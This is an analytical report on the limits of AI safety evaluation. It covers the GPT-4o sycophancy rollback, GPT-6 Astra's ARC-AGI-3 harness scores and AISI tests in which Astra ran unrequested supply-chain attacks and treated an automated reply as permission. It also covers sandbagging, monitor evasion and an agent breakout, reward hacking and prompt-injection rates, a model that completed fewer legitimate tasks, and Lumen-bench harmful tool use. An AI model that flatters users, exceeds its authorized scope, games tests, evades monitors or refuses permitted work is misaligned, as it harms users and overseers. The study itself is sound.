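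Averaging is a problem partly because benchmarks with the same safety label often rank models quite differently, as Desai and colleagues found. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, and finds that one factor explains 47% of the variation in the results and three explain 77%. HarmBench lies at one end of the first factor, and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, lies at the other. A model that becomes stricter will tend to gain on HarmBench and lose on OR-Bench-Hard, so their average could stay the same while the model's behaviour changes a great deal.

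Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can rank overall safety well enough for some purposes, but they advise keeping the behaviours separate when a decision depends on one of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, similarly recommends reporting capability, robustness and disclosure separately instead of as one safety score. HELM already has results for every item, so it could publish separate scores for direct, scenario and copyright requests without new testing.

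### How common the faults are

These audits looked closely at a few dozen benchmarks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with the way engineers assess risk in other fields. The review first appeared in January 2026. Its counts come from people reading and labelling each benchmark, and the researchers ask readers to treat the counts as rough.

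| Fault | Share of the 210 benchmarks | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only risks that its makers already knew about | 81% | Search for new failures with automated attacks and outside testers |
| Relies mainly on pass-or-fail rates | 79% | Estimate how often each failure would occur in use |
| Does not distinguish between levels of harm | 83% | Borrow a severity scale from a field such as medicine |
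| Does not spell out its blind spots | 66% | State which risks and settings it leaves out |
| Does not base its definitions on an established framework or standard | 62% | Define the harm and say whose judgment counts |
| Uses only single exchanges | 68% | Take test cases from real conversations |

Other proposals are to record the exact version of every model and judge, to report uncertainty, and to keep revising a benchmark with people from the communities it concerns. The review criticizes HarmBench, one of its examples, for reporting a single success rate across very different kinds of harm.

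The most useful repair for a buyer is a simple formula that connects a refusal rate with the requests a model will actually receive:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

Yu and colleagues apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate speech. Both rates are high and fairly close, but hate speech came up almost three times as often. For every million requests overall, the formula therefore gives about 69 harmful answers involving hate speech and 11 about self-harm.

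A second calculation estimates the yearly legal cost of copyright failures. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright requests in HarmBench. The researchers assume that about 1% of requests are attempts of this kind, that about 0.2% of infringements lead to a legal claim, that a medium-sized service receives 3.6 million requests a year, and that an average claim costs $31,591. Multiplying these numbers gives about $14,000 a year. The chance of a legal claim is a rough guess, and the researchers say the total is accurate only to the nearest power of ten. The benchmark supplies only one of the five numbers, so a buyer with a thousand times as many users would face a much larger bill for the same score.

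Such estimates have to match the decision they inform. For a trial benchmark, Yu and colleagues tested how popular chatbots respond to American teenagers who talk about their mental health. In conversations about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimate about 14 times as much potential harm from the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate would help a regulator decide which company to inspect first. A clinic choosing between the two models would have the same patients either way, so it should ignore popularity and compare the answers.

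## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good results and a missed fault

Even a sound test can't reveal a fault it doesn't measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, after nearly all its tests had gone well. The new version was badly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company then published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May and explained why OpenAI had released the update despite its own testers' doubts.

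OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Users noticed the fault right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More worryingly, OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT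 each week, and some relied on it for deeply personal advice.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, rating each answer with several reward signals, and adjusting the models to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

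An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model writes a frank answer and a flattering one. The frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the signal from users, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins, 0.72 to 0.66. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins, 0.72 to 0.64, and training makes the model more flattering.

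OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. In its first account, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, it gave an early assessment that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. Neither account gives the weights or describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fault came from the thumbs-up signal.

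### The evidence before the launch

OpenAI's usual review gave the decision-makers four main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it measured | Result | Could it have revealed sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Only the tests of chat and personality, which were too narrow |
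| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether the model helps malicious users, but also its answers on subjects like suicide and health | High enough to reach the final group | Only in extreme cases |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who tried the new version | Users liked it | Not from approval alone |
| Expert testers | Impressions from long conversations with the model | Some felt that it was slightly off | Yes |

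The mathematics and coding results had little or no relevance to this fault. In the 2024 audit described earlier, more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. But sycophancy can hurt users who mean no harm, and a model that refuses every request for help with a crime may still encourage someone to quit a job on impulse. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making up facts) and deception, but it mostly used these tests to track progress, not to block launches. It checked for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, only in models that might be more capable than any previous model.

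The A/B tests were the most misleading, because people tend to like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, whether they read about hypothetical situations or talked to the model themselves. A sycophantic model is therefore somewhat more likely to get a good A/B result than a non-sycophantic one. OpenAI's good result suggested that users would enjoy the update, but it should also have slightly raised the company's estimate of the risk of sycophancy.

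Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a selection process that made this worse. Engineers created many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Because all the finalists had high scores, the choice between them depended mostly on the A/B tests. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. If some of the finalists flattered users more than others, choosing the best-liked one would have favoured flattery.

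### The testers' warning

The expert testers were the only reviewers well placed to notice the fault. OpenAI calls their work a "vibe check" and expects them to judge whether a model's answers seem helpful, respectful and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

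Both versions could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never raised it as a formal objection. The difference matters because it is worse to overrule testers who have named the fault than testers who have a vague feeling. OpenAI has an interest in describing the warning as vague, while the testers may remember it as clearer than it was because events proved them right. The testers' notes from the time would settle this, but OpenAI's accounts leave them out, along with the evaluation scores, the number of users in the A/B tests and how much those users preferred the new version. OpenAI's admission that the launch was "the wrong call" is easier to believe, since a company gains little by inventing such a mistake.

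OpenAI says it asked whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch because the users who tried the model had responded well. Because OpenAI framed the question this way, the testers had to justify a delay, while nobody had to show that the model wasn't sycophantic. No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to set against the A/B results.

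Bayes' rule shows how misreading one favourable result can make a serious warning look minor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had put the chance of serious sycophancy at 10%, and that a sycophantic update does well in A/B tests 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a sound one. The good A/B result should then have raised the estimate to about 15%. If testers are four times as likely to feel uneasy about a sycophantic model as about a sound one, their unease should have raised it further, to about 42%. Someone who mistook the A/B result for reassurance, and treated it as half as likely with a sycophantic update as with a sound one, would have reached only about 18%.

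### Bad judgment or a missing test

Outsiders disagreed about what had gone wrong. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, emphasized in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "hadn't run the right tests", though he called this only part of the story.

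OpenAI's account supports both explanations. The company admits that it had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, that its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch it, and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. It also says it should have paid closer attention to the testers, who already had evidence of a problem.

OpenAI didn't know how sycophantic the model was because it had no test for sycophancy, but that doesn't explain why it treated users' approval as an answer to the testers' doubts. It could have postponed the launch and built a test, since it already had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Even a test might not have been enough, because bad results on OpenAI's existing tests for hallucination and deception didn't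 normally stop a launch. Bad judgment therefore seems the more important cause, although a clear score for sycophancy would have made the right decision much easier.

This conclusion benefits from hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt uneasy every time, their reaction to this update was weak evidence of a fault.

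### What OpenAI kept and what it promised

The rollback didn't fully remove the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that it didn't want to lose. This choice didn't require anyone to mistake those gains for evidence of safety, because OpenAI knew about the fault and accepted it in exchange for greater capability. Its public accounts described the restored version only as more balanced.

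The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for less than a week, so it can't explain problems that continued through the spring and summer. It's unclear from these cases how much sycophancy contributed, but they show why a model's agreeableness matters for deployment risk.

In May, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability, a bad personality and similar behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions or imperfect measurements and A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the burden of proof in April would have fallen on those who wanted to launch rather than on the testers. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates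 along with their known limitations.

### Sycophancy in later system cards

In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores, a kind of measurement that OpenAI had lacked in April. On a fixed set of conversations chosen because they might elicit a bad answer, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast model's answers to free users than in GPT-4o's, and 75% less common for paying users.

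OpenAI gives the reduction in sycophancy in real conversations but not the starting rate. For free users, a 69% reduction would leave a rate of 3.1% if GPT-4o had been sycophantic in 10% of its answers, but 0.31% if it had been sycophantic in 1%. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if it tested the model with the same grader, part of the improvement may come from the model learning what that grader rewards. In the card's section on sycophancy, OpenAI doesn't say what score would have stopped the launch.

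Later cards focus on related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and for how the model responds to signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI then made these tests part of its standard safety review before a launch, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). That document has no separate sycophancy score, and neither do the safety sections of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) or *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally. But a model that praises the soggy cereal cafe could pass every test of emotional reliance, so a buyer can't use those tests in place of a sycophancy score.

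The newer tests are part of the launch review, but a worse result doesn't necessarily stop a launch. The table shows the share of answers that broke OpenAI's policies in deliberately difficult conversations. The tests changed between the two releases, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| New model and test | Previous model | New model | Early results with real users |
|---|---|---|---|
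| GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health | 5.6% | 11.7% | Slightly better, but uncertain |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance | 1.4% | 5.5% | Worse, but uncertain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% | No increase seen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% | No increase seen |

OpenAI called the changes in GPT-5.1 slight and released it. It acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm result was a statistically significant decline, but released that model too. It noted that bad answers hadn't become more common in online experiments, and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

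As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead after a warning from one source and a favourable result from real users. The favourable result is more relevant this time because OpenAI looked for harmful answers instead of asking whether users were pleased. But when harmful answers are rare, a small online test can easily miss an increase in them, just as a vibe check can. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 document that such results are uncertain.

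By September 2026 OpenAI required some behavioural tests before a model could be used even inside the company. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations" that Astra models had to go through before most employees could use them as coding agents. OpenAI introduced these evaluations as part of its response to Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which is a very different risk from flattery.

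## GPT-6 Astra: launch scores beside tests of misbehaviour

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with an almost perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which its previous model had scored 7.8%. Less than four weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which Astra attacked software it had no permission to touch. Both results concern the same model, so we can ask how much a reader could have guessed about the second from the first.

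### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

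| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between harnesses is 45 points at the "high" setting and 80 at "low". Luck accounted for about 0.9 points at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, so the choice of harness can matter far more than the differences buyers usually argue over. In the Standard column, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none, which should make readers careful with single results.

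The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface so that providers can be compared. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its own developer built, so a customer who plans to use those features should expect something closer to the adapter result. Someone estimating what a criminal could do with the model should also start from the better result, since a criminal would use the better set-up.

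OpenAI had argued for the second set-up before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, with its reasoning retained and long conversations condensed. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI's complaint was fair, because a score that leaves out a product's memory is a poor guide to the product, though the company had an obvious interest in proposing a new harness after a poor score. ARC Prize will now publish both results for each model, with labels. The twelve results in the table cost about $359,000, two-thirds of it for the Standard harness, and the foundation doesn't state in its post who paid.

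### The number that spread

OpenAI claimed in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The post also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That figure comes from the adapter runs, and the baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level. The Japanese version of the post translates Kamradt's "our" baseline as one that OpenAI set, so a Japanese buyer would mistake an outsider's check for the company's own.

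ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

The AGI question still took most of the attention, according to launch coverage by The Next Web (2026). Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made the same comparison without a caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so about 40% of the reported jump came from the change of harness. The article's title overstates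 the harness's effect, because Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol when both used the same one.

On launch day, the trade magazine article *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported both results in its headline. Willison led with the 99.9% score but explained why it differed from the 62.7%. Neither score measures what Astra does when nobody has told it to stop.

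### Attacks that nobody asked for

AISI, part of the British government, tested a version of Astra before the public release. It gave the model a simulated security exercise and defined which systems it was allowed to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's programs rely on) against targets outside that scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

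AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear wording can't explain all of its behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who counted only requests for permission would have ranked Astra as the most careful of the three.

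AISI measured the 29.2% rate with the cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity, switched off, so it is not the chance that a customer's copy of Astra will attack someone. If those filters stopped 95% of the attacks (an invented figure), the rate in the same exercise would fall to about 1.5%. Most customers also never give a model a security exercise. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could bias the result either way, since a model that detects a test might behave better because it is being tested or worse because no real system is at stake.

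Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations, and not only with OpenAI's models. AISI found during one of its routine cyber evaluations that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

### OpenAI's own safety results

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. It also describes Astra as harder to jailbreak and better at resisting instructions hidden in web pages or documents. OpenAI did all of this testing itself, apart from some outside attempts at jailbreaking.

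One simulation used tasks from OpenAI staff's own use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, about half of Sol's 73. If the flags are independent of one another, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and Astra's true rate was probably between 30% and 70% of Sol's. However, flags for searching for credentials became more frequent even though the total fell. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks and so has a reason to stress the danger, but these numbers come from OpenAI.

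The same overview reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, and less likely to put incriminating information there. This weakens the comparison, because if the monitor that raised the flags relied on this reasoning, part of the drop could come from Astra revealing less. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stresses that it had asked for the evasion in these adversarial tests. It has added monitoring for misbehaviour wherever outside customers let Astra use tools.

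*GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, rejects outright any broad claims about alignment drawn from measurements on mundane tasks. Its author had raised the same objection when Anthropic made such claims. Socket is milder, saying the results support the conclusion that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but don't establish that it will stay within its scope everywhere.

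Both sets of results can be right, because they cover different work. On everyday coding, Sol drew a serious flag about once in 740 tasks and Astra about once in 1,600. In AISI's exercise, Astra's failure rate was 22.9 percentage points higher than Sol's. If a company's agents do mostly everyday work, Astra's small advantage there disappears once about one task in 320 resembles AISI's exercise. This estimate treats a flag and a completed attack as equally bad and ignores the classifiers, so the true break-even point could be quite different. Still, an accounting firm and a security-testing company could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about which model is safer for them.

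### Whether a launch score could have predicted the attacks

A model completes an unrequested attack only if it tries one and succeeds:

P(completes an attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

Capability scores bear on the second factor, how often attempted attacks succeed. As an invented example, suppose Sol attempted an attack in 25% of runs and succeeded in a quarter of those attempts, for an overall success rate of 6.3%. If Astra attempted an attack in 30% of runs and succeeded in 97% of those attempts, its overall rate would be 29.1%, close to the real figure, with hardly any change in the tendency to attack. AISI's summary suggests that this tendency also increased, because Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models. But some of the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra could come from skill alone.

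ARC-AGI-3 measures exploration and planning, which an attacker needs, so a high score should have slightly raised a reader's estimate of the second factor. OpenAI's launch post had more relevant scores, from two hacking benchmarks. Willison quotes Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for Sol, and its 42.4% on ExploitGym, against Sol's 30.3%. OpenAI had also placed Astra at its Critical level for cyber capability. A reader who discounted all the launch scores as marketing would have missed the hacking results.

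AISI's later work shows that a model's ability to carry out an attack can differ greatly from its willingness to attack unasked. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. This time it told the models to break in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The unrequested attacks in September had happened in fewer than a third of runs. Sol never succeeded on this harder test, yet it had completed a few unrequested attacks, so a poor result on a difficult capability test doesn't rule out misconduct against easier targets.

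The December result came under conditions that favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. It would also not be surprising for a model with a true success rate of 80% to succeed 11 times out of 11. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, but it told British organizations to review their risk assessments.

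The launch evidence was misleading about the first factor, willingness. OpenAI's alignment results were the only published figures that addressed it directly, and a reader who extended them to security work would have expected Astra to stay in scope more often than Sol. ARC Prize added a small reassurance in a footnote, reporting no sign that Astra tried to break out of its sandbox in extra runs where it could write and execute its own code. A maze game gives a model little reason to try, so the footnote was almost irrelevant to what AISI found.

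In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. News of the incident gave buyers a stronger reason to ask about scope than any benchmark could. AISI says information from earlier incidents helped it assess Astra's behaviour. Studying past incidents helps only with faults that earlier models have already shown, and AISI calls the search for new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem.

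### Hazard rates across many models

Three OpenAI models are too few to show whether capable models generally behave better or worse. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica, drawing on a TechCrunch report, describes separate rates for individual hazards, including reward hacking, prompt injection, manipulative design and ideological bias, so a buyer can look up the hazard that matters to it.

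Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task, as when an agent asked to fix a program changes the test that detects the bug. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also had among the highest rates.

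In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI will read, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers compromising them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. More attempts would raise these rates. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Argon's 2.3% would equal about 0.16% per attempt, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed 14% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the risk could rise faster.

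The tracker's 0.8% figure is for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, so these results can't simply be added to the evidence about GPT-6 Astra. A low rate of cheating on tasks also doesn't show that a model will respect the limits of a security exercise. Comparisons with a capability index also need to match the exact model, since Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon are different products despite sharing a family name.

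The best-behaved models on both reward hacking and prompt injection include some of their developers' strongest, and Flash is Google's cheaper line. Capability and good behaviour may therefore go together for these two hazards, although they moved in opposite directions in AISI's exercise. But iAfrica gives reward-hacking rates for only five named models. Two random rankings of five models have a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, about 8% of the time, so even a close match with a capability index would be weak evidence of a link.

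Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has ties to companies whose models it ranks. It developed 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models did badly on both hazards, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Neither tie shows that the rates are wrong, but a buyer choosing between OpenAI and a competitor should know about Kolter's board role.

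### Price, competence and harmful requests

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, October 2026), a larger comparison, lets readers check how models' conduct relates to other things a buyer can see. It gave 30 models 108 plainly unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. Each model had 21 ordinary office tools, including one that filters candidates and one that deletes files. The study repeated the requests in five languages, with different kinds of social pressure and with two system prompts, for 194,400 trials in all. A trial counted as harmful if the model used a tool to carry out the request, whatever it wrote in its reply.

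Across the 30 models, the rank correlation between price and harmful actions was −0.378, so more expensive models tended to take somewhat fewer harmful actions. Price rank explains only about 14% of the variation in harm rank, and with 30 models the true correlation could be close to zero. The table groups the models by a weighted average of their prices, with a quarter of the weight on input text and three quarters on output text.

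| Price per million tokens | Models | Median rate of harmful actions | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $0.28 | 9 | 2.53% | 0.39% to 27.55% |
| $0.32 to $0.98 | 7 | 6.03% | 0.08% to 42.28% |
| $1.14 to $2.28 | 8 | 4.34% | 0.05% to 45.99% |
| Above $2.28 | 6 | 0.17% | 0.00% to 1.50% |

The correlation understates how consistently the most expensive models did well. All six had rates of 1.5% or less, so a buyer who picked any of them would have avoided the worst results. But ten of the 24 cheaper models also had rates that low, and price doesn't help buyers find them. The exact version is a better guide. Four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family had rates between 15% and 46%, while four from its successor, Qwen3.5, were all below 3%. The smallest Qwen3.5 model cost about a ninth as much as Qwen3-14B, which had the highest rate of all.

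Price is only a rough stand-in for capability. Bonás and colleagues also gave every model 11 legitimate tasks that used the same kinds of tools, such as paying an authorized invoice, in each language and with each prompt. Across the same 30 models, the rank correlation between the number of these tasks completed and the rate of harmful actions is about +0.23. Models that completed more legitimate tasks took harmful actions slightly more often, but chance could easily produce a correlation that small. These tasks also don't measure general capability, and a model that refuses too much will complete fewer of them. Neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out any harmful requests, but Haiku completed only 61 of the 110 legitimate trials, while Gemini completed all of them.

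The harm rates depend on the judgments of another model, OpenAI's o4-mini. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and agreed with o4-mini in 89% of them on whether the action was harmful, but nobody checked its judgments in Hindi or Mandarin. The paper has no funding statement. Its authors work at Tropic AI and Maritaca AI. Maritaca made two of the models tested, but these ranked 15th and 20th safest, which gives no sign of favouritism.

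A buyer who read only a model's replies would miss some of the misbehaviour Lumen-bench found. In about one in twelve cases where a model took a substantive action, it refused or objected in words but carried out the harmful request anyway. Language also affected the results. Even with a system prompt telling it to refuse unethical requests, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B acted harmfully in 1.2% of English trials and 40.2% of Hindi ones.

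That prompt affected the results more than most choices between models. The overall rate of harmful actions was 13.64% without it and 2.76% with it. A buyer can add such an instruction to any model with little effort. However, the requests in Lumen-bench were deliberately clear-cut and came from a user who wanted the harm done. In AISI's exercise, Astra carried out attacks without being asked, and clearer instructions didn't stop them completely.

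## DeepSeek and US federal purchasing: what public buyers are shown and what they ask for

Few buyers could run a test like AISI's, but a government can run one and publish the results. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The evaluation compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The table gives the main results from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

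| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | V3.1, the most capable | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks |
| Cost of similar performance | V3.1 | One US model cost 35% less on average |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528, the most secure | 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Overtly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | Complied with 94%, against 8% for US models |

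DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the announcement that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that its weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The capability results don't support that claim of danger. A model that is worse at software engineering may waste a buyer's time, but it isn't necessarily easier to hijack. The hijacking and jailbreak results do support the claim, and would even if DeepSeek had scored highest on every capability benchmark.

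The capability results are for V3.1 and the security results are for R1-0528, so a buyer who combined the first and third rows would be describing a product that doesn't exist. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, so a buyer who chose V3.1 for its capability scores presumably got a model that was easier to hijack.

The hijacking ratio also leaves out the underlying rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%. An agency whose AI agents read email from strangers would want to know which, since even the safer model might be unacceptable in the second case. The 94% figure is easier to interpret, but it applies when users are trying to break the model, so it matters more for a public chatbot than for a tool used by a few trusted employees.

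### Objections to the comparison

CAISI isn't a neutral party. NIST describes it as a key element in efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the label "adversary AI", which implies that the models are hostile before the reader has seen any results. CAISI's partiality is a good reason to distrust the report's wording. It is a weaker reason to distrust the rates, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the jailbreak test.

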